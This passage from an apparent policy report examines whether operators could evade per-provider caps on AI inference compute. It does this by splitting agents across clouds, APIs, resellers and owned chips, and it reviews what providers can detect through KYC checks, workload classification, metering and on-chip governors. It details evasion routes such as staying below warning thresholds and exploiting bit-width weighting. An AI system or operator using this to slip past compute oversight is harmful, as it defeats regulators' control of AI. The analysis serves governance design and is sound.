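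Testing many candidate solutions needs even less contact between agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used 12 tasks that a program can score, such as speeding up code or completing a formal proof. They gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, a budget of 100 agents working for 12 hours. Ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The researchers also tried one team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten small teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. A single team did better with 64 members than with 100.

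This result is a problem for regulators because the best arrangement is also one of the easiest to split. The ten teams need no contact until the scoring program compares their results. Aguirre's definition would still count all ten, since a better result from any losing team would have changed the final output. But a provider running one team would see only that team.

Extra attempts at the same problem bring diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is approximately

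μ + σ√(2 ln N)

for large N. Going from 1,000 attempts to 3,000 adds only about 0.3σ. An operator who tripled the computation by using three providers would therefore gain little on a problem that 1,000 attempts had failed to solve. The formula is rough. It predicted whether small teams would beat independent agents on 9 of the 12 tasks, and it did worst where scores were far from normal.

Work on many independent targets has no such diminishing returns. In one of Moonshot's examples, a swarm looks for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. With three times the computation, the swarm would cover about 300 niches in the same time, if the operator has that many worth covering.

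### Work that does not

Splitting an agent helps least when each step of reasoning depends on the one before. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that need several facts in sequence, such as finding a film, then its director, then the director's birthplace. Single agents and teams had the same number of tokens for thinking. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39% correct and the teams averaged 31% to 38%. Single agents came first or were statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning.

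Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarizes. The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, and then a team that filters the material may catch up or do better.

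For some problems, no design would make a divided agent much faster. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of simulating certain physical systems, where each state depends on the one before. More providers can run more simulations, but they can't finish any one of them much sooner.

Building software involves both kinds of work, because sub-agents can write separate modules but the modules must fit together. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked agents to build whole programs and checked the programs with hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. If computation rises in line with cost, an operator would need three or four capped shares for that improvement. Lyu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of its own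 multi-agent research system, in which Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance and that most coding tasks have fewer truly parallel parts than research does.

Better coordination can improve a divided agent's results. *AutoSwarm* (2026) presents a system that sets acceptance requirements for each agent's contribution and has agents review shared work. The system raised pass rates on long command-line tasks by 10 to 15 points with three different models.

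### Keeping shared work consistent

Sub-agents in Codex all edit the same folder on one machine. A team spread over several providers can't do this, so it needs another way to share files. It could keep a master copy at one site, which every sub-agent reads and updates over the network, or a copy at each site, which is faster to use but can diverge from the others.

Network delay hardly matters when a sub-agent spends minutes on a change. The harder problem is that another sub-agent may alter the same file, or something the change depends on, during those minutes. This also happens inside a single data center, so distance probably makes the problem only slightly worse.

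Mieczkowski and colleagues found that when agents chose their own jobs instead of receiving assignments, they overwrote each other's files and started jobs before the necessary earlier work was ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19, and the typical team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent. One advantage of self-organized teams was that faster members could take over work from slower ones.

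Assigning jobs centrally avoids many of these conflicts, but then everything passes through the orchestrator. If 300 sub-agents each sent a 1,000-token report, the orchestrator would have to read 300,000 tokens, more than the 256,000-token context in which Moonshot tested Kimi K2.5. Other agents could summarize the reports first, but details might be lost. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scored ten models as orchestrators and found that they were consistently worse at combining results than at dividing or assigning work. It also found that running more sub-agents at once did not reliably save more time.

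### Scale, speed or both

Splitting mainly defeats a cap's limit on scale, the number of copies that work together. If each of three providers may run 10^20 FLOP/s for the same operator, the operator can run 30,000 human-speed copies instead of 10,000. Almost none of that increase is lost when the jobs are independent. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) similarly contrasts Amdahl's law, which concerns finishing a fixed amount of work sooner, with Gustafson's law, which concerns doing more work in the same time.

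A cap on the whole agent might not stop this kind of growth even if nobody split agents across providers. Ten thousand agents that each serve a different customer and never use one another's results are separate systems under Aguirre's definition. Their computation counts together only once something combines it, such as an orchestrator that reads all their reports before issuing a new plan. A per-provider cap would count all the agents on one provider's machines together, but the operator could avoid this by spreading them across providers.

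Splitting an agent does less to overcome the limit on speed, though the cap isn't always what sets that limit. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is too high to slow a single chain of reasoning. Splitting can shorten a task with parallel parts, but the measured gains are far below the hundredfold speed in Aguirre's example of the chief executive. By Amdahl's law, a team can't work 100 times as fast as one of its members unless at least 99% of the work can be done in parallel.

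But people may lose track of a system because of how much it produces as well as how fast it works. A manager who can check 20 reports a day can't supervise 300 sub-agents that each write one a day, even if every sub-agent works at a human pace. So a split agent could defeat part of the purpose of the speed limit by being large.

### Whether better models still need teams

Splitting may matter less as single agents improve. Kim and colleagues found that using a team of agents tended to give no benefit or make results worse once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task's cases. That threshold is an average from a statistical model that explains well under half of the variation in results, so it is not a reliable guide to any particular task.

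Lyu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. On a hard task, rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests and a team passed 77%. When told to examine the original program thoroughly first, the single agent reached 75%. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent passed 88% without that instruction, and sub-agents added only 2 points. The newer model worked longer and checked more before stopping, which had been one of the main benefits of a team. Restarting a single agent with an empty context also recovered some of the team's advantage in long runs.

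The objection is convincing for tasks that one agent can nearly complete, but weaker for harder ones. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model, teams added little on the tasks that were easy for it but still clearly beat independent agents on the difficult ones. Better models may also be better orchestrators, as the larger models' gains on BrowseComp suggest. A more capable agent reduces the computation needed for thousands of separate jobs only if it uses less computation on each job.

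Even where the objection holds, it does little to reassure a regulator. If one agent can do under the cap what previously took a team whose combined inference exceeded it, the operator no longer needs to split anything, and the regulator has to lower the cap to get the same effect.

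## How many providers an evader would need

When a cap is lowered, an operator who wants to split an agent needs more providers, but each provider's share is smaller, so more companies can sell one. Which effect matters more depends on how far above the cap the operator wants to go.

### Counting the shares

Let R be the total rate that the operator wants and s the largest rate it may run with one provider. The number of providers it needs is

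N = ⌈R / s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Suppose an operator wants 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times Aguirre's cap. If it may run 10^20 FLOP/s with each provider, it needs ten providers. If it stays 10% below each limit to be safe, it needs 12.

According to Nvidia's published figures, a B200 chip performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rental price of $9.52 per chip-hour in late November. The table applies these figures to three limits. The middle one, 10^18 FLOP/s, is Aguirre's reporting threshold. It is close to the threshold in the US rule of November 2026, which is 12 million TPP, or 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic.

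| Limit per provider (FLOP/s) | Providers needed for 10^21 FLOP/s | B200s per share | Rent per share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 10 | 20,000 | $1.7 billion |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 200 | $17 million |
| 10^17 | 10,000 | 20 | $1.7 million |

The operator rents 200,000 chips in every row, for about $16.7 billion a year, but the kind of seller it has to find changes. Few companies can supply 20,000 B200s, while almost any company that rents out AI chips can supply 20.

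But there may not be enough companies for the lower two rows. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a survey of the market for rented AI chips, tracked 209 providers, up from 124 thirteen months earlier. At 10^18 FLOP/s each, all 209 could supply 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about a fifth of what the operator wants. At 10^17 each, they could supply only 2.1 × 10^19. The survey probably misses some small sellers, but at that lower cap the operator would need almost 50 times as many as it lists. Some sellers may also not be independent. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* notes that the market includes brokers and aggregators. Two of these may offer the same machines.

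With around 200 sellers, an operator can't get much beyond 200 times a per-provider cap unless it opens several accounts with the same provider and the provider fails to connect them. Smaller targets need far fewer sellers. An operator who wants 10^18 FLOP/s under a per-provider cap of 10^17 needs ten, each supplying 20 B200s or 50 of the older H100s. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) cites a single week's sample of advertised H100 prices from 34 providers. At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, renting all 500 H100s would cost about $15 million a year.

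### Number formats and idle chips

These chip counts assume 8-bit numbers. A B200 is about half as fast on 16-bit numbers and twice as fast on 4-bit ones, so a share of 10^20 FLOP/s takes 40,000 B200s at 16 bits but only 10,000 at 4 bits. The newer GB300 performs about 15 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by the nonprofit Epoch AI, so the same share takes fewer than 7,000 of them. Vera Rubin, the next generation, should reduce the count again and is already selling. Its systems brought Nvidia $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

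None of this changes the number of providers if the law counts every operation alike. But if the law weighted operations by bit length, as TPP does, a limit equivalent to 10^20 16-bit operations per second would allow 4 × 10^20 4-bit operations, and the operator who wants 10^21 would need three providers instead of ten. A model performs about the same number of operations per token in either format, so the operator could quadruple its output with each provider by switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

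Chips also rarely reach their published speed, mainly because they wait for memory during decode. Epoch AI modeled a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, and calibrated the results against real tests. Its figures imply that the rack reaches about 60% of its peak speed when it overlaps prefill with decode and reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. A rack that only wrote answers, for 100 users at a time, would reach at most 5%.

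This matters if the law counts the peak speed of the chips that a customer rents, which is easier to establish than the operations they perform. If the chips run at a fraction u of their peak, the operator needs

N = ⌈R / (u × s)⌉

providers to get a real 10^21 FLOP/s. With a limit of 10^20, that is 17 providers at 60% and 200 at 5%. If the law counts operations actually performed, ten providers remain enough, but at 60% each of them has to supply about 33,000 B200s instead of 20,000.

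A fixed limit on peak speed also allows more agent work as hardware improves. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents, measured by memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By that measure, each unit of peak speed supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so a regulator would have had to cut the limit by almost half to keep its effect.

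### The argument from training

The best-known argument that this kind of evasion is impractical is about training. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) observe in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training computation as the last. If a government sets its threshold slightly above current models, a developer who wants to train the next generation without crossing it has to divide the run among more than ten providers. They consider it a formidable challenge to find that many with enough capacity, and harder still to use them all without detection. If training runs keep growing while the threshold stays fixed, the number of providers needed grows at the same pace.

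Reaching ten times an inference cap takes ten shares, as it does for a training threshold, but the reason for the factor of ten doesn't apply to inference. A training run at 1.2 times the threshold is hardly worth hiding, because the resulting model would be little better than a legal one. But an operator whose agent runs at 1.2 times an inference cap gets up to a fifth more work done and needs only two providers.

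The scarcity of sellers applies only partly to inference. Heim and colleagues wrote about training runs that needed tens of thousands of chips in one place, joined by a very fast network. A large inference share consists of thousands of separate model copies, so a provider can supply it from several data centers without a network built for training. The operator also avoids most of the performance penalty that Heim and colleagues expect from dividing a training run.

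Inference is harder to split among providers than training because an inference cap limits the rate of computation, so the operator has to run all its shares, and pay for them, at the same time. A training threshold limits total computation, so a developer could train part of a model with one provider and then move to the next. Heim and colleagues want providers to record each customer's rate of computation partly to catch this.

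### Who could sell a large share

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, each with the 8-bit speed of one H100, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A share of 10^20 FLOP/s takes 50,000 H100-equivalents, and the operator who wants 10^21 FLOP/s needs 500,000. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the operator needs only 2.5% of the total.

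Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of these chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter (some 5 million H100-equivalents), and Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All five except Meta have large cloud businesses, and each of those four is probably big enough to supply one share.

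The operator would then need six more sellers. Outside the five giants and China, other owners held roughly 4.8 million H100-equivalents, and six shares of 50,000 would take about 6% of that. Finding six separate companies that each have that many to spare would be harder. CoreWeave, a specialist that supplies OpenAI, is a plausible candidate. The others are difficult to count because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of the world's chips under "Other". Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for only about half of its data center revenue, which suggests that smaller buyers hold a good deal of hardware.

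The number of qualified sellers is likely to grow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is four times what the operator needs. So although the five giants have increased their share, smaller providers almost certainly own far more computing power than they did when Heim and colleagues wrote.

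However, the chips a provider owns may not be free to rent. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It expected the shortage to be worst for the long texts that agents work with. An operator who wanted ten blocks of 20,000 chips would be bidding against the largest AI companies.

It would also need to be nearly as rich as they are. Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion at an annual rate, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The operator's $16.7 billion a year is more than 40% of that. Older chips would cost somewhat less, about $12 billion a year for 500,000 H100s at the $2.74 an hour that customers were actually paying for each in October. Long contracts might lower the price further. An operator who needed the full rate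 for only one day could in theory pay about $46 million, if that many chips were available at short notice.

Only a very large company or a government could pay such bills for long. A provider would probably examine a customer closely before signing a contract worth $1.7 billion a year, and its lenders might too, so ten secret contracts of that size are hard to imagine. But buying from several providers isn't suspicious in itself. OpenAI gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its computing from Amazon and Google.

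### Buying answers instead of chips

An operator can use a model API instead of renting chips. The customer sends text to a model that someone else runs and pays for each token. The large clouds all offer such APIs, both for open models and for models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. An operator could therefore run sub-agents on the same model through several sellers.

The usual definition of a compute provider leaves out services that offer ready-made models, so a per-provider cap that followed it would not limit how much computation an operator could buy through them. Heim and colleagues count only companies that let customers decide how to use the hardware, though they add that the same measures could help regulate model services. Aguirre's definition does include computation bought this way.

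A provider serves many API customers on the same chips at once, so no particular chips belong to any one customer. To count a customer's compute, the provider would have to multiply the customer's tokens by the operations per token. Each token takes about two operations for every weight the model uses on it, plus the operations needed to relate it to the earlier text. Customers often can't do this calculation themselves, because companies that sell closed models rarely disclose the models' sizes. An operator who wanted to obey the cap therefore might not know how close it was to the limit.

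Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply very roughly 10^11 FLOP per token, counting both input and output tokens. At that rate, a share of 10^20 FLOP/s amounts to a billion tokens a second, close to the 1.2 billion a second that Google was processing across all its products. Few API sellers could serve a customer of that size, and none could overlook it.

Smaller shares look like ordinary business use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million a second. If the models they used were similar to Kimi K2.6, that is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is above the middle limit in the table. A share of 10^17 FLOP/s would be about a twentieth of that. A regulator who set a per-provider limit of 10^18 FLOP/s would have to decide whether a large company's staff count as one customer. If they do, large companies would have a legitimate reason to use several providers,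 which would make an evader harder to distinguish from them.

### Owned hardware

Operators can also run part of an agent on their own chips. At Aguirre's price of about $50,000 per B200, the 20 chips in a share of 10^17 FLOP/s cost $1 million, excluding electricity, buildings and staff. That is as much as seven months of rent at November's price. The chips for a share of 10^20 FLOP/s would cost $1 billion.

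If the law treats the owner as its own provider, owned hardware adds just one share, however many data centers the owner has. Heim and colleagues argue for this treatment, so that a company can't avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. Such a rule would constrain the biggest owners. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, or 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The operator in the example could run its whole agent there and would have no engineering reason to split it.

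The rule's weakness is that owners report their own use and have an obvious reason to report too little, whereas a cloud company has some independence from its customers. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and protection for whistleblowers, but an inspector has to know where the chips are. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024, and it leaves such chips out of its ownership figures. If they had all been H100s, they would be enough for two shares of 10^20 FLOP/s each, or 2,000 of 10^17.

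## What a single provider can know about a customer's computing

A compute provider can measure fairly accurately how much computing a customer uses, and it can often tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. But it can't tell from those measurements whether a job is part of an agent that also runs elsewhere. For that, it has to rely on what the customer says or on outside information.

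### Five layers of evidence

Heim and colleagues sort the information that providers could use into five layers. They drew on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Layer | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
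| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip | How busy the processor and its memory are | Some providers collect it | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Program, model, prompts and outputs | Normally not | Not applicable |

Billing records are reliable because the provider controls the machines, but they show only how much computing a customer could have done. The customer's code and data would reveal far more, but providers generally promise not to look at them except to keep the cluster working or to comply with the law. Some also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to inspect a customer's data (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for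 Compute Providers*).

### Recognizing inference

Workload classification means using signals visible from outside a job to infer what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a nearly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. A service that answers users' questions would usually look different, because requests keep arriving from outside and the load changes with demand.

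Under one proposal, a provider would first run known jobs on each type of cluster it offers and record the signals they produce. It could then use those records to set simple thresholds or train a classifier. When a customer rents a large cluster, the provider would ask what the customer intends to run, compare the answer with the signals from that cluster, and investigate unclear cases.

In the best-known test, researchers trained classifiers on a public set of records from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT. The classifiers told ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy, which is a different task from separating training from inference. Heim and colleagues add that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, so real customers would be harder to classify. Even a 5% error rate might be too high. If ten of a provider's 1,000 customers were doing what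 the regulator was looking for, and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise about 50 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

Deliberately disguising a workload would make it even harder to classify. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware, Ansari found that nobody had systematically tested how well classifiers work on disguised workloads. Disguise usually wastes computing, so Heim and colleagues think it might be too expensive for large training runs.

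The classifier's accuracy hardly matters for a split agent, though, because the operator doesn't need to hide the type of job. Even a perfect classifier would only label each share as inference, and each share is below the limit.

Classifying work as training or inference would matter more if a law capped inference but not training, since a customer above the cap would have a reason to describe its inference as training. The two can be hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model generates large numbers of answers and learns from their scores, so much of the work is inference.

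### Counting the operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's job used. The simplest method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours of use and an assumed utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. The provider has everything except the utilization in its billing records.

If a provider doesn't know a customer's chip utilization, billing records give a less accurate estimate of computing for inference than for training. Suppose a customer rents 200 B200 chips, with a combined peak of 10^18 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures imply a utilization of 5% to 60% for inference, so the customer's true rate could be anywhere from 5 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If the cap were 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, billing records couldn't show whether the customer had broken it. The load in a large training run is steadier,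 so a provider can assume a typical utilization with more confidence.

A provider can narrow its estimate of a customer's computing by taking measurements on the machines. Chips contain performance counters that record how many instructions they execute, although the provider may need a tool from the manufacturer to read the counters. The flow of data to and from a chip's memory gives another estimate. Power consumption is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

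As Heim and colleagues note, a customer's total operations are an upper bound for any single job. If that total is below the cap, no agent the customer runs entirely on the provider's machines can exceed it, so the provider doesn't have to work out which job used which operations. A total above the cap doesn't prove that any one agent exceeds it, because the customer may be running several unrelated agents.

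API sellers can count tokens instead. In a September paper on inference, Ansari found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all already report the tokens used in each request. They also report reasoning tokens and tokens read from a cache separately. Counting cached tokens separately can make a large difference for agents, which keep sending the same long context. If 90,000 tokens of a 100,000-token prompt come from the cache, the model processes only 10,000 new ones, and a regulator who counted the whole prompt would overestimate the computation for reading it about tenfold.

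### What the count leaves out

In the earlier example of a market-analysis agent, instance A reads company filings on one cloud at 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, well below a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. Its provider would see a customer using at least 12,000 B200s for inference. A business that sold summaries of filings would look the same to the provider. The agent as a whole breaks the cap only because instance C, on another cloud, combines A's notes with instance B's.

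Network traffic is unlikely to reveal that a customer has split agents across providers. Providers measure the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and Heim and colleagues suggest using those records to judge whether outside machines took part in a job. This should work better for training than for inference, because sites that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. One full set of updates for the 70-billion-weight example model takes 140 GB at 16 bits. A 1,000-token note from A to C takes about 4 KB, and businesses routinely send far larger files between clouds.

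Even a provider that noticed the connection wouldn't know whether an analyst had substantially rewritten the notes before C saw them, because nothing on A's machines would show it. If an analyst had, Aguirre's definition would exclude A's computation.

The difficulty in detecting a split agent comes from company boundaries rather than distance. Heim and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward for a provider to detect a training run spread across several of its own data centers, since it can see all of them. The same should be true of an agent whose parts all run at one provider under one customer's name.

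An API seller can learn somewhat more about a customer's computing than a company that only rents out chips, because the prompts pass through its systems. It might see a prompt that describes the model as one of several sub-agents reporting to an orchestrator. But many lawful products work this way, and the prompt need not show where the other sub-agents run. The seller may not have the text for long either. According to Ansari's September paper, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default and offers some customers the option of having none kept. Such logs would be more useful to an investigator who already suspected a particular customer than to a seller looking for suspects.

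A regulator could also have the provider ask customers whether a job exchanges results with AI systems elsewhere. This question could be added to the declarations that Heim and colleagues propose, which cover what a customer intends to run. The provider would have no good way to check the answer, but an honest operator would reveal the split, and a dishonest one would have made a false statement that a regulator could punish later.

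### What a know-your-customer rule requires

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a business to establish who its customers are before serving them. Egan and Heim proposed adapting the idea from banking to companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing. Their proposal covers model development and leaves inference as a possible subject for later policy. Most of it would also apply to inference, because a provider can establish who a customer is without knowing what the customer runs.

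The provider would collect the customer's company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would also identify the key staff and every beneficial owner. Egan and Heim take their definition of a beneficial owner from US financial rules, which cover anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or otherwise exercises substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing is for, and watch for use that doesn't match the answer.

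One of their warning signs is a customer who claimed to be running a model but appears to be training one. This would be of little help here, because inference is the harmless activity in that comparison, so an agent split across providers would not trigger it.

Their warning levels would help more. Providers would track each customer's total and take notice at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. For a cap of 10^18 FLOP/s, the equivalent warnings would come at 5 × 10^17 and 8 × 10^17. An operator that ran each share just below the cap would trigger both. To avoid both, it would have to stay below half the cap at each provider, so it would need about twice as many providers.

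Egan and Heim expect few false alarms because they think customers will mostly be either far below a training threshold or clearly above it. This is less likely to hold for inference. A company's use of inference grows with its business, so a fair number of honest customers would probably pass through the warning zone every year.

Large customers already go through something similar. Egan and Heim observe that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team, which wants to know that the customer can pay. API sellers also deal directly with large customers, because they limit the tokens each account can use and a customer who wants much more has to ask for it. Ansari's September paper gives Anthropic's published maximum as 10 million input tokens a minute. If each token took 10^11 FLOP, roughly the figure for Kimi K2.6, that would be 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s,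 far below the caps discussed so far.

Identity checks can fail when the customer is determined to deceive. Heim and colleagues mention websites that claim to use AI to produce convincing photographs of false identity documents, and say the same technique could produce false business papers. For the largest customers, they point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks perform in risky cases, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. A provider could realistically do this for a few dozen customers, but not for thousands.

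Providers also need a reason to look closely, because they lose revenue when they turn customers away. Banks, for example, largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions for more than a decade, while regulators did not enforce it. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, according to Egan and Heim, but customers also became more evasive.

### The US proposal of January 2024

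The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud computing in January of that year. It would require US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing that customers can use for their own programs) to verify the identity of foreign customers when they open an account and while they keep it.

The proposal has three main parts, according to the National Law Review. Providers and their foreign resellers would maintain a written program for identifying customers. The department could restrict or prohibit access by particular foreign persons or from particular countries. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer they knew was training a large model that could assist in cyberattacks.

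Such a rule would make it easier to identify who was behind a foreign operator's shares, whatever the operator used them for. But the reporting duty applies only to training, and the proposal neither limits inference nor makes providers count it. The identity checks would not apply to US customers, so an American company could split an agent among American clouds without giving any of the information the rule requires.

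The proposal does not seem to have become law, though its current status is uncertain. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders behind the proposal. That alone did not rule out the identity checks, because they rest on Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in 2021 to counter foreign cyberattacks.

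Critics objected to the breadth of the checks, which would cover every foreign customer, not just those with large AI clusters. Heim and colleagues report complaints that the checks would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make US clouds less competitive. They avoid the question by limiting their own proposal to the largest users of AI computing.

### When the customer has customers

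Many companies that rent chips from a large cloud rent them out to others. The large cloud knows the reseller but may not know which company uses the chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the 2024 proposal would require foreign resellers of US clouds to run identification programs too. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate "sublessors" where relevant.

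A cap that counted computing only by account would miscount businesses that rent through resellers. Suppose a reseller rents 1,000 chips from a cloud provider and rents 200 to each of five unrelated businesses. The provider sees one customer with 1,000 chips and might treat it as over the limit, although none of the five businesses is close. If one operator instead rents chips through several resellers that all use the same provider, the provider sees several customers instead of one. The provider has the best measurements of how much computing is used, but each reseller knows its customers' names.

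A workable rule would have to specify who identifies the final user and who counts the computing. The simplest arrangement is probably for the reseller to identify its customers and give the cloud provider a fixed identifier for each one, so that the provider can add up each customer's use. This would depend on the reseller's honesty, and a reseller in another country might be beyond the regulator's reach.

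An API business may run an open model on rented chips and sell the answers to thousands of customers. The cloud provider can count the operations, but the only customer it sees is the API business. The API business knows each customer's tokens but not what the customer does with the answers. If the customer builds the answers into a product for other people, neither the cloud provider nor the API business knows who those people are.

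Large clouds also resell other developers' models and sometimes keep their own records of how customers use them. According to Ansari's September paper, Google keeps prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain advanced models on its cloud, including some of Anthropic's, whatever the developer's own policy. So two companies may hold evidence about the same request. Under legal limits, they would need to agree on which of them reports it, or a regulator could count the same computation twice.

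### Meters and governors in the chips

Companies that run agents on their own chips report their own computing use, so several researchers have proposed putting a meter inside the chip, where the owner can't easily tamper with it.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes, in its appendixes, a remote "governor" that would oversee any fast-networked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. The hardware would send the governor measurements and requests to do more computing. Whoever runs the cluster would also report its total computation to a government agency. Later, the hardware would also report directly to an international agency, making it harder for a dishonest owner or government to alter the figures.

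The threshold makes more sense for training than for inference, because the model copies in a large agent don't need a fast network between them. Hardware could run a large share of an agent without forming the kind of cluster the rule describes. If the cap fell to 10^17 FLOP/s, many clusters able to exceed it would also be too small for the governor to cover. A regulator could instead apply the requirement to every advanced chip, at greater cost.

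Today's chips have some of the necessary parts. Ansari notes in an April paper that the H100 already tracks its operations, memory accesses and power consumption. But Nvidia designed those counters to find faults, and the chip's basic software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. They might be good enough for domestic rules with cooperative providers.

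Two other designs would be harder to defeat. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops working when its allowance of computation runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. The other routes everything entering or leaving the AI chip through a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. This is easier to protect physically, but nobody has published a figure for how much it would slow the chip.

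Both are years away. Ansari's April paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. Aguirre wants US hardware requirements within about a year. He suggests that software updates could meet many of them on existing chips, but agrees that lasting solutions need new hardware. His schedule therefore probably depends on the weaker kind of meter at first.

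A perfect meter would give a regulator reliable totals for every cluster, including those that companies own themselves, but it would still record the parts of the market-analysis agent as separate, lawful systems.

### Tracing results instead of counting them

The technology closest to Aguirre's definition is a certificate attached to each output. It would use cryptography to tie the output to the input, model and protected hardware that produced it. If A's and B's notes carried such certificates, and C's hardware recorded them, an inspector could trace the final analysis to all three instances and add up their computation.

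No company in the September paper's sample sells this. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, but mainly so that their own systems can recognize it when a customer sends it back. Ansari estimates that technologies at the same stage as full certificates need another five to ten years.

Receiving providers would also have to require certificates. Without one, C's provider couldn't distinguish a sub-agent's note from something a person wrote. A regulator would have to decide how to count text that arrives without a certificate. The gap would remain if all such text counted as human-written, but counting it all as AI output would burden everyone who types a prompt.

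### How ready the tools are

Ansari's April paper covers 20 mechanisms based on hardware and clouds, and the September paper covers 20 that operate when a model answers a request. Both rate them as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The table compares the mechanisms that matter most for an inference cap.

| Tool | April: hardware and clouds | September: inference services |
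|---|---|---|
| Records of use | Deployable | Deployable |
| Identifying customers | Near-term, as a legal duty to check | Deployable, as account identity without full KYC |
| Workload classification | Deployable with cooperative customers, near-term against evasion | Near-term |
| Measuring power | Deployable as a rough guide | Speculative for single requests |
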